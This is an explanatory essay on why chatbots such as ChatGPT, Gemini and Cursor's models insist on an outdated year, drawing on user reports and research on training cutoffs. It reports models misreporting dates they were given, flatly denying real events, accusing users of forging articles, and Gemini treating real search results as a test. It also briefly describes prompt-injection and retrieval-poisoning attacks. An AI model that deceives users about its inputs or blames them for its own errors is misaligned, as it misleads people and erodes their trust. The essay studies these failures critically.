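In early 2026, Cursor seemed to be giving its models the wrong date. In *Today is the Wrong Year*, Datahenge (2026) asked the assistant to give the date without checking the internet. It answered that it was Monday, February 9, 2025, based on the context provided at the start of the conversation. The year should have been 2026. Others found the wrong year in newly created license files.

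Cursor's staff at first agreed that the software was at fault. One wrote that the "user_info" block, which the software adds to each conversation, was giving the year as 2025. They released a fix, but the reports continued. In March, *User_info shows wrong year (2025 instead of 2026)* (Igor_Treptau, 2026) described wrong timestamps in files for updating a database. A Cursor employee later wrote in Datahenge's thread that the problem was "quite baked into the model itself" and that changes to the system prompt had produced mixed results.

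In June, staff rejected the original diagnosis. A user had reported that the context contained "Sunday Jun 14, 2025". Staff replied in *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026) that the software had supplied the correct date, citing the weekday as proof. June 14 was a Sunday in 2026 but a Saturday in 2025. The model had kept the weekday, day and month but replaced the year with one from its training. The earlier reports fit this pattern, since February 9 was a Monday in 2026 and a Sunday in 2025.

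The weekday is not quite proof, because faulty software could also attach a wrong year to a correct weekday. But a simple fault of that kind would probably appear every time, and this one was intermittent. *Incorrect year in agent context (user_info shows 2025 instead of 2026)* (2026) reports that the date was correct again when the user who started the thread returned to it.

Igor_Treptau had checked the block by asking the assistant to display it. That test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the assistant could change the year as it writes out the block. The text that Cursor's servers send would show which is correct, and the staff member who reported that the year in it was 2026 was in a better position to know.

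So a case that looked like a wrong date in the prompt was probably a model misreporting a correct one.

### Searching with the wrong year

A search tool doesn't help much if the model searches for the wrong year. In March 2026, a Cursor user asked how to collect performance data from some programs, and the model added "2024" to its search query, according to *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* (2026). Users had seen the same problem in May 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to searches in Cursor. One of them wrote in *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025) that reminding the model of the date seemed to help.

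Chatbots commonly rewrite a user's question before searching, and the new query can include an outdated year. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on a type of cancer drug, which ChatGPT turns into a query ending in "2025". If a model used the wrong year in such a query, the search would return old pages that seemed to confirm the mistake. A good search therefore often depends on the model having the right date.

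### Why next year was not 2027

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, they wrongly answered the question "is 2027 next year". One answer, quoted in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026), correctly gave the current year as 2026 but put 2027 two years away, gave 2028 as next year, and placed 2027 after it. The answer listed several sources. Another version gave the current year as 2025 "as of early 2026".

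Landymore found that other assistants made the same mistake but quickly recovered. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, began by denying that 2027 was next year, then apologized and corrected itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", gave the date as January 15, 2026, worked out that next year would be 2027, and reversed its answer. Gemini 3 got it right the first time.

Most of these answers stated the right year, so a missing date can't explain them. The AI Overview cited web pages, so a missing search doesn't explain its error either. Those pages may have contributed to the error, since a page written in 2025 would correctly describe 2027 as two years away, and the summary could have combined that with the new year. The same statement would also have been common in the models' training data.

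The order of the words probably mattered too. A reply that opens with "No" gives the answer before the arithmetic. ChatGPT and Claude had the necessary information from the start, but they reached the right conclusion only after writing out the current year.

Google's AI Overviews had already made a related error in May 2025, when they gave wrong answers to the question "Is it 2025?" Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) reported that they then began answering correctly. The confusion over 2027 came about seven months later. This fits Marcus's view that companies fix individual questions and leave the underlying weakness in place.

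### How much a missing date or search explains

In eight of the eleven cases compared in the previous section, the model had been told the date, or probably had been. The literal claim that nobody told the model the date therefore applies to few of them.

A broader claim is that the model had no information, such as a search result, that it had good reason to trust over its training. This explains Karpathy's dispute and the false answers about Maduro well, and it may explain many of the complaints about AI Studio. It does not explain Blair's newsletter, where the system prompt gave the correct date, or Bing, which named the right day before arguing for the wrong year. It also does not explain the error over 2027 or the Cursor reports.

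A missing date or search does not explain the accusations. Three chatbots that lacked the same information treated users very differently, so something else must have determined their tone. ChatGPT flatly denied the premise of the Maduro question, apparently without searching. Gemini 2.5, which had the wrong year and quite possibly no search tool, politely suggested a mix-up. Gemini 3 without search accused Karpathy of faking his evidence.

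Marcus writes that Perplexity "wrongly blamed the user", and the Tow Center warns that such answers could persuade people that someone has manipulated them. Their explanations address the false answer, but not why a chatbot would blame the user for it. Skipping a search leaves the model without facts, but doesn't give it a view of the user's motives.

Karpathy's case doesn't show that the lack of a search caused the model's accusations. They stopped when the search ran, but the search also gave the model the right year, and ending the disagreement would have stopped the accusations whatever their cause.

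## The view that the old year is built into the model's weights

The second explanation is that training leaves an old year in the weights, and that a stated date only partly displaces it. In several disputes, the model had the right date but still reasoned as though it were earlier. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its system prompt when it treated Blair's newsletter as fiction. Cursor's models probably received "2026" but wrote "2025".

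The most direct evidence comes from a Stanford study by van Adrichem and colleagues, who measured the year a model treats as current in two ways and traced each measure to a stage of training. None of the methods they tried reliably changed both years at once.

### Reading the year from verb tense

The first measure, the associative current year, is the year at which a model's verbs switch tense after the words "In [year] there". To find it, the researchers compared the probability of the past forms with that of the present and future forms for each year. It is the first year for which

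p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

Present and future forms count as one category because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

Suppose a model gives the past forms 62% and the other forms 31% after "In 2022 there", 50% and 43% after "In 2023 there", and 35% and 58% after "In 2024 there". The associative current year is 2024, because it is the first of these years for which the past forms are less likely than the others. These percentages are invented, but 2024 is the real result for OLMo2-7B, a version of OLMo 2 with about 7 billion weights and training data up to December 2023.

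The switch from past to present remained consistent across different wordings. The researchers tried six other openings and twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and the same sentence with "is".

Across 13 base models (those with pre-training only), the associative year tended to lag the year of the training cutoff, with an average error of 0.85 years. It was one or two years earlier in eight models, matched in four, and was later only in OLMo2-7B. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but the result for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

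### Where the two years come from

The associative year comes from pre-training. The Allen Institute pre-trained OLMo 2 in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. The associative year of the smallest version, OLMo2-1B, was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted verbs in samples of the training text, wherever "In [year] there" came directly before one of the five forms. By that count, the text switched tense at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The model's tenses roughly follow those in its training text, and later training barely changed them.

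The second measure, the declarative current year, is the average year a model gives in response to ten prompts. Some prompts were direct ("Today, the year is") and others indirect, such as a request for a yearly summary with the current year at the top. After pre-training, the answers did not match the cutoff, and they did not consistently match the year that appeared most often in the training text.

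Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, fixed this. It trains a model on sample requests and good replies. Afterwards, OLMo2-1B named 2023 every time. The model may have learned how to answer a question properly, or it may have picked up the year from the samples.

To separate the two, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered samples. In one version, they removed every sample that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model consistently named 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answer consistent, but a control model trained on the unaltered samples named 2023. The control was also more confident, with an average probability of 47.5% for its answer, compared with 19% for the model trained on the reduced data.

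Eight other versions used samples in which the four-digit numbers were shifted by a fixed amount. Adding 200 produced a model that named 2223 as the current year. All eight models named the shifted year or came within a year of it.

The year a chatbot gives therefore depends heavily on the dates in its post-training data. If a company reused sample conversations from an older product, its new model could give an old year even if the pre-training data was recent. This could explain why some chatbots insisted on a year well before their release, although the study did not examine any commercial chatbot's training data.

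The two years also seem to work differently inside the network. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity that governed tense. When they swapped one year's activity along that direction for another's, the verb's tense changed to match. This resembles the way models retrieve facts, with the year as the subject and its tense as the fact about it. When the researchers switched off parts of the network to study the declarative year, the parts that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question, so the researchers found no single place where the model stores the year it names.

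### Attempts to change the year

If the two years are separate, changing one may leave the other as it was. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B with three methods:

- stating a target year in the system prompt;
- fine-tuning on samples with shifted years, as described above;
- editing the weights directly, with one technique for the named year and another for the link between years and tenses.

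Each table cell gives the model's stated year, followed by its associative year. The prompting results are for the version fine-tuned with a date line in its system prompt.

| Target | Stated in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the named year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
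| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The weight edits give the clearest evidence that the named year and the associative year are separate. Editing the named year made the model name the target year in all eight cases but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Editing tense brought the associative year within six years of every target, but the model still named 2022 or 2023.

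Fine-tuning on shifted years worked better than the study's summary suggests, at least for shifts forward. It failed to move the tenses back to 2017 or earlier, but targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058 produced associative years of 2029, 2040 and 2050. Developers need to move a model forward by a few years, so they might have more success than the failures at 1988 and 2223 suggest.

The main result for prompting also needs qualifying. The model named 94.6% of the 351 target years but matched its tenses to only 1.7% of them, or about six. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six successes must be among the twelve targets in that range. The model therefore got the tense right for about half of the years close to its cutoff. That is still a poor result, but it is a better guide than 1.7% to date disputes, which usually concern a gap of only a year or two.

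The researchers tried the same kind of prompt on larger and newer models, and size did not reliably predict the results. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, named every target year but matched their tenses to it for about 1% of targets or fewer. The 27-billion version matched its tenses for 53.3%, the study's best result. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion version named the target year 98.6% of the time, but the 27-billion version did so only 29.6% of the time. The 4-billion version matched its tenses to the target year more often (39.9%) than it named the year (23.1%).

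### Why a model can lag behind its official cutoff

A model's training data can run up to a certain date and still consist mostly of older text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that a model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, on every version. Perplexity is lowest for the versions most like the model's training data.

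The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions before 2023.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this. Much of the training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 contains many pages copied from Wikipedia years before. Developers' software for removing duplicates also misses copies that differ in small details such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, the training data may contain several old versions of an article and only one current version.

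Repeated text can also make a model match a later date. The standard Pythia models were deliberately trained on three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and they matched that month closely. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies matched an earlier date.

The lag appeared in text that people revise. For *New York Times* articles, which mostly stay as published, the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. This suggests that an old year in the weights affects some claims more than others. The training data contains many outdated answers to "Who is the mayor of New York?" that can compete with the current one, but no earlier version of a single surprising event.

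Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the perplexity method to five newer models with cutoffs in December 2023 and found best matches between September 2018 and November 2020. OLMo2-7B best matched the Wikipedia of September 2018, but it switched tense at 2024 and, after fine-tuning, named 2023. The year in a model's weights therefore depends on what one measures.

Other studies found similar gaps by asking questions. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) compiled about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff in September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. They then fine-tuned it on correct answers for 2022, without mentioning any date, and its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. They had mostly chosen questions that the model already had some chance of getting right,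 so the training probably brought out newer facts that were already in the weights.

*NeoQA* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on multiple-choice news questions dropped sharply around March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December 2023. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for such drops in many models, using 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered in advance. They also asked models for their own cutoffs:

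- **gpt-oss-120b**, an open OpenAI model, dropped in September 2023. OpenAI's stated cutoff is in mid-2024, but the model gave its cutoff as September 2021.
- **Grok-4**, from xAI, dropped in late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. The model gave November 2023.
- **Claude Sonnet 4** dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its stated cutoff is January 2025. Between the two drops, it declined to answer nearly half the questions.

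The drops are an imperfect measure, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events even when it could answer them. The self-reports are more informative here, because a chatbot that places its cutoff in 2021 may dismiss events from 2022 as unknown or imaginary, even if its training data covers them.

In September 2025, Willison posted an example of this kind of mistake. He had asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024, and it replied that the date was in the future, although Google's documentation gave the model's cutoff as June 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this example along with Karpathy's dispute.

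### Newer facts that the model has but does not use

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the new one, or it may have learned both and still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, separated these possibilities in four open base models with up to 8 billion weights, using 8,746 changes of office, such as the replacement of a company head or head of state. For each model, they excluded changes where it could not readily produce the newer name even when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining cases, depending on the model, it preferred the older name when the question had no date and the newer name when it did.

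Putting a date before the question led the model to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Hossain and colleagues also copied the model's internal state at a single layer from a dated question into the same question without a date, which changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. The newer fact was in the weights, but the model did not give it when the question had no date.

Much larger models have the same problem, sometimes far more often. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belonged to, and at least 20 knew about the reform. Of those 20, 14 gave the new province alone in no more than 11% of their answers when the question didn't include a date. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question made most of them give the new province.

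Phan and Nguyen tested models on 80 questions that left out the old province's name, and where they put the current date made a large difference. With the date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. GPT-6 did so at least 70% of the time even with reasoning on. With the date in the question and reasoning on, 7 of the 8 models tested, including GPT-6, never gave only the old province.

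Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may set the present, while a date in the question indicates which period the question is about. The date's effect on later messages may matter more to a user who corrects a chatbot. When the date came from an earlier turn in the conversation or from a date tool, 69% to 99% of answers generated without reasoning still gave only the old province. A model can accept the date in one message and fail to apply it in the next. This could explain ChatGPT's relapse over Mayor Mamdani, but Gurko's account doesn't include enough detail to confirm it.

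One weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the tests of date position after seeing their main results and ran most of them once. Some outdated answers may also be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district can be read as a question about the old map. When the question used only a new place name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first. But this reading does not justify every model's outdated answers, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

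### From verb tenses to arguments

The Stanford study may explain why Gemini 2.5 correctly dated a document review to April 2025 and then objected that events from that January were in the future. If the year a model names is separate from the year its tenses imply, it can get the first right and the second wrong. The study also found that without practice on date lines, OLMo2-1B named the stated year only about half the time, which makes it less surprising that a model in the Cursor reports would read "2026" and write "2025".

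However, a model's choice of verb tense is weak evidence of whether it will believe recent news. Van Adrichem and colleagues also ran the tense test with events instead of years, using openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, more than two years after the models' cutoff, yet the OLMo 2 models still favored the past tense, as they did for every other event on the list. The associative year therefore mainly describes how a model handles four-digit years. It does not show that the model would treat an article about a 2026 event as a report from the future.

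The models in the study were also small and openly available, with at most 27 billion weights, and the researchers scored short completions. A commercial chatbot can write several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers, and in doing so it can detect that its facts are older than the date in its prompt. The Vietnamese results show that such reasoning is not always enough, but they concern addresses, and no user was arguing with the model.

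Karpathy's dispute is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this explanation, in which the weights fix the model's belief about the year. Turning on search did not change Gemini 3's weights, yet the model accepted that it was no longer 2024 after a single search, so good evidence could override whatever old year the weights contained. Williawa's report that Gemini sometimes rejected its own search results supports the strong version, but each account comes from a single user. It is more plausible that the weights bias the model toward an old year without preventing it from accepting the right one.

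Bing's switch from 2023 to 2022 is a closer test of the explanation. Its prompt gave 2021 as the end of the model's knowledge. A model with an associative year of 2021 or 2022 could easily treat December 2022 as the future while correctly naming February 2023 as the present, as Bing did in its first answers about the film. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing changed the year it had named. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the named year is much easier to change than the associative year.

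The same weights produced 2023 and then 2022 within a few messages, so the weights alone cannot explain why Bing switched. The user's question forced a choice, and the film's release date explains 2022 better than the end of training does. When another user tried the same film, Bing kept to 2023. The old year in the weights may have caused the original mistake about the film and made 2022 an easy way to resolve the contradiction. This is a guess, because no one outside the companies could measure the associative year of the model behind Bing.

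None of these experiments measured hostility. Although all 13 base models had an associative year, a preference for "is" over "was" after a certain year doesn't show how a model will treat the person asking. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 both insisted that the year was 2024, but only Gemini 3 accused the user of faking evidence.

Researchers could run a better test by editing a capable chatbot to make two copies that differ only in their associative year. They could then show both copies the same recent news and have a user insist that it is real. If the copy with the older year rejected the news more often, the old year would be a cause of the denials. If it also accused the user more often, the old year would be at least an indirect cause of the hostility. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited only a model with 1 billion weights, which is probably too small to carry on such an argument.

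## The view that the model reasons carefully from an outdated premise

The third explanation is that the model reasons soundly from an outdated belief about the date. This could account for the accusations as well as the denials. If the year really were 2024, an article dated November 2025 would have to be a forgery, a mistake or fiction, and the model would have reason to suspect the person presenting it.

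### Why some doubt is reasonable

Some users lie to chatbots, and anyone can paste in a fake article that looks like a BBC report. Language models have made such fakes easier to write. An assistant that accepted every startling claim would help spread hoaxes, and it would be sycophantic, which is no better than being stubborn.

*DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on attacks against chatbots that look up documents before answering, explains that models often follow a retrieved passage if it is coherent and sounds authoritative. This helps when the passage is newer than the model's training, but attackers already exploit it by planting false passages that override something the model had right. Newer and stronger models may be harder to fool because they check the passage against what they learned in training, the same habit that causes mistakes in date disputes.

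Plausible falsehoods lower a model's accuracy the most. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that relied on its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt included highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

All this justifies a model in wanting confirmation of startling news, but a flat denial needs evidence that the event did not happen.

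### Illustration 1: a year in which nobody uses the model

A hypothetical model has training data that ends on December 31, 2024. The developer releases it on November 15, 2025, and people use it equally every day for 365 days, starting that day. Of those days, 47 fall in 2025 and 318 in 2026.

| Year | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0% |
| 2025 | 13% |
| 2026 | 87% |

The model is ten and a half months behind on its first day and about sixteen and a half months behind on an average day. Its best single guess for the current year is 2026, even though it has no training data from that year, and 2024 is the only answer in the table that is certain to be wrong.

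These dates are close to Gemini 3's. Storyboard18 reports that the model's pre-training data extended only through 2024 and that Google released the model on November 18, 2025.

A model can work out that the current date is later than its training cutoff without knowing its own release date. Its training data can teach it that every model is released some time after its cutoff, and even the developer's testers talk to the model after its data ends. So a model that begins with "it is 2024" has skipped a step that careful reasoning would include, and that step would have made a user's remark that the year is 2025 unsurprising.

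### Illustration 2: silence counted as evidence

A surprising event is harder to judge than a new year. Bayes's rule gives the standard way to combine an initial doubt with new evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. The numbers below are invented.

1. Before hearing any news, a model puts the odds of the event at 1 to 1,000.
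2. A user reports the event and pastes an article. The model judges this testimony 1,000 times more likely if the event happened. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%.
3. The model notices that it has no memory of the event and treats this as 100-to-1 evidence against it. The odds fall to 1 to 100, or about 1%.

At a probability of 50%, the model should reply that it cannot tell whether the event happened, but at 1% it will probably deny it. The drop from 50% to 1% comes entirely from step 3, which is a mistake. If the model's training data ended before January 2026, the data will contain no reports of that month's events, whether or not they happened. The absence of reports is equally likely either way, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

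This is an argument from silence, in which someone concludes that an event did not happen because they have found no record of it. It works only if they would have seen a record had the event happened, so a model could fairly use it only after searching today's news and finding nothing.

A model can deny knowing about events that are in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any events from November 2023 onward. When the researchers added a hint to the system prompt that its knowledge extended into that month, it gave information about the November 15 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

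### ChatGPT on Maduro, April 2026

In the transcript that the blog In That Howling Infinite published in April 2026, ChatGPT repeatedly uses the argument from silence. The blog's author was discussing American foreign policy with ChatGPT and mentioned that US forces had taken Maduro to New York for trial. ChatGPT replied that he was still president and still in Caracas. The author had already spent a month arguing with it over whether Sanae Takaichi was prime minister of Japan, a point ChatGPT had conceded the same day.

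When the author objected, ChatGPT said a real capture would have led to front-page coverage everywhere, ruptured diplomatic relations, emergency sessions at the United Nations and retaliation from Maduro's allies. "None of that has occurred," it wrote. This is step 3 of the illustration, in which the model presents its lack of information as a fact about the world.

The author then told ChatGPT that Claude had called it too confident about recent events. ChatGPT agreed and wrote that it should have said it was not aware of the event and that a recent event would need checking, but it immediately denied the capture again. It also considered the true explanation and dismissed it, writing that this was not a "maybe the training data missed it" situation because so large an event would leave a trail everywhere. But text collected before an event would not report it, however large the event was.

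The author supplied evidence one piece at a time:

- **A list of news outlets and official bodies**, apparently from a search by Claude. ChatGPT suggested that software had stitched together a false consensus, or that the pages were spoofed. It asked for the link or text of an actual article.
- **A BBC report.** ChatGPT called it fabricated or corrupted, partly because the byline lacked spaces and the word "ADVERTISEMENT" appeared in the text. Both are common when someone copies and pastes a web page.
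- **An Associated Press report from April 7.** ChatGPT wrote that the more authentic it looked, the more revealing its flaws became. It complained of "internal contradictions" and, later in the same reply, that the story was "almost too coherent".
- **An extract from Trump's State of the Union address of February 24.** ChatGPT called the wording an exaggerated pastiche of Trump's style.
- **The full speech.** ChatGPT replied that it contained too many momentous events to be real.

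By this stage, no document could have changed ChatGPT's answer, because it took rough text as a sign of forgery and polished text as a sign of skilled forgery. Under Bayes's rule, contradictions in a report cannot count against it if their absence would too. ChatGPT treated political silence the same way. When the author asked why Washington had stopped talking about Venezuela, ChatGPT took the silence as a sign that nothing had happened. When the author pointed out that Trump had talked about the raid in his address, ChatGPT answered that if the raid had happened, he would have mentioned it constantly.

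Some of ChatGPT's caution was fair. The BBC report, the AP report and the speech all reached it through one person, so they were not independent evidence, and a single forger could have produced them all. But this was a reason to remain undecided, whereas ChatGPT claimed that the evidence was overwhelmingly against the capture.

### Which version of ChatGPT, and whether it searched

The blog gives no version number and does not mention whether search was on, but the replies contain clues. ChatGPT's reasons why the full speech had to be fake included a US operation in Iran called Midnight Hammer, a NATO agreement to spend 5% of GDP on defense, and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. All three were real, the first two from June 2025 and the third from September 2025.

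A model with data from late 2025, or with a working search, would probably have recognized them. Most likely, this version had little data from after the spring of 2025 and ran no search when it answered. A later exchange supports this reading. ChatGPT offered to check the capture against reliable reporting and the author told it to go ahead, but its reply cited only "the material in this conversation".

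The transcript also has stray words in Hindi, Arabic, Armenian and other languages within English sentences. A person inventing the conversation would be unlikely to add them, so they make the transcript more credible, but they do not show which model produced it.

### The concession and the postscript

Later that day, the author brought up a news story about an American soldier who had won about $400,000 by betting on the raid. ChatGPT accepted that several outlets were reporting a real incident but still questioned the raid itself. After the author told it to investigate, it concluded that Maduro appeared to be in US custody.

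The story about the bet was not obviously better evidence than the full text of a presidential address. ChatGPT's new account also relied on details from reports it had just called fabrications, such as the US recognition of Delcy Rodríguez as Venezuela's leader, so the evidence it already had was enough to support the conclusion. It may have mattered that the author introduced the bet as an interesting story instead of as proof, or the evidence may simply have accumulated, but one transcript is not enough to tell which.

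ChatGPT still denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York. The author pasted in Gurko's article about the same error, which ends with ChatGPT repeating the denial. ChatGPT mistook that denial for a second opinion supporting its own, and wrote that "even Claude (or the second pass)" had flagged the problem.

On May 22, the author asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani. It said yes, and explained that it had fallen back on an "older baseline" and treated uncertainty as certainty. In its next message, it partly withdrew this, saying it had implied it had evidence for the reversal when it did not. It never said that Mamdani was mayor. That would be reasonable for a model with no access to news, but ChatGPT can search, and Mamdani had been in office for almost five months.

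The Maduro dispute reaches step four of the five-step scale in a mild form. ChatGPT said they disagreed because fabrications had fooled the author, but added that the author had not been careless. Gurko's dispute also reaches step four, since he reports that ChatGPT told him he was confused and should check his sources.

### Real search results taken for fiction

ChatGPT could suspect that the author had forged the articles, but Gemini 3 Pro had no such reason to doubt results from its own searches. Jeff Kaufman looked at its reasoning about such results in February 2026, and his post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives four examples.

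| Question | How the reasoning treated the information |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Dates in 2026 and a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were "fictional projections" |
| Did the vice president host an episode of Charlie Kirk's show? | The results were "almost certainly simulated", and the model was probably being tested |
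| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user wanted predictions or fiction, or the system clock was wrong |

In the third example, the model noted that its prompt gave the current time as February 12, 2026. This should have settled the question, but the model counted it as further evidence that it was in a test.

The suspicion is hard to dislodge because a good simulation of 2026 would contain the same articles and the same date as the real 2026. Since no document can distinguish the two, the model has to judge by how common such simulations are. Models encounter them fairly often, because developers often evaluate models in invented scenarios. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes Gemini treating such scenarios as puzzles, simulations, traps or safety tests. Gemini was right that they were contrived. But most conversations with a released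 product involve real people asking ordinary questions, so an assumption that made sense in evaluations is a poor one there. The model makes a similar mistake in the first illustration, where it also neglects the circumstances in which people use it.

Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway. For example, it correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the Department of War. The doubts took time and computing power, but in his examples they did not turn into accusations.

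One commenter on the post wondered whether the problem was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. Such attacks often try to convince the model of something odd about its situation, so training it to resist them might teach it to distrust odd information in general, including real news. The commenter offered no evidence for this conjecture.

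### Experiments on memory and context

Researchers have often tested what a model does when text in its prompt contradicts what it learned in training, and the results vary greatly. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a passage with other names, and models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the contrary answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares the two experiments and attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites an experiment in which models given 50 to 100 passages gave the remembered answer less than 3.6% of the time.

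By that standard, ChatGPT's resistance to the BBC, the AP and a full speech is unusual. A finding in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) may help to explain it. When a prompt contains evidence both for and against a remembered fact, models, especially larger ones, tend to fall back on memory. In a long dispute, the model's own denials are part of the prompt and might act as evidence for the remembered fact, though the experiments did not test this.

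The other finding comes from ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. According to the summary in *MillStone* (2025), models were very receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they had learned. They were also more sensitive to conflicts of dates or logic than to plain misinformation, and an article from what the model takes to be the future is a conflict of dates.

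### When models change their minds

The most relevant experiment on contradiction shows that the same model can be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then passed on advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. The other model was fictitious, so they could fully control the advice.

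They also varied whether the advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it or was blank, and whether the prompt showed the model that answer. With six levels of accuracy, this made 36 conditions. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each.

| Condition | Changed answer when the first was hidden | Changed answer when the first was visible |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
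| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when it was shown that answer, even though the answer contained no new information. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

Kumaran and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the bias. To check whether the model was just copying the earlier text, they gave it an easy task about even numbers and replaced its first answer with a wrong one. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, which means it was still processing the question. In another version, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The bias disappeared, and the model switched answers in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The model favored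 the earlier answer only when the prompt presented it as the model's own.

The researchers also compared the model's changes in confidence with those required by Bayes's rule. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 56%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, which in this example would lower it to about 27%. Supporting advice changed its confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount.

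Sycophancy alone does not explain this pattern because, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and it should not stick to its own answer. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer too much to criticism, while a separate bias toward consistency makes them stand by what they have already said. Which tendency is stronger seems to depend partly on confidence. When its first answer was hidden, the model switched readily below a confidence threshold and abruptly became resistant above it. The threshold was 96% for advice that was 70% accurate.

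This may be why a chatbot can accept correction on one question and resist it on another. If ChatGPT began almost certain that Maduro was in power, it may have been too confident for contradiction to change its answer. It could also see its earlier denials throughout, as in any normal chat. These are extrapolations from multiple-choice questions to long arguments, and the researchers leave free-form conversations to future work.

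Opposition does not reliably make models less sure in longer exchanges either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 three-round debates on policy questions and privately rated their chances of winning after each round. Both sides tended to expect victory, although only one could win.

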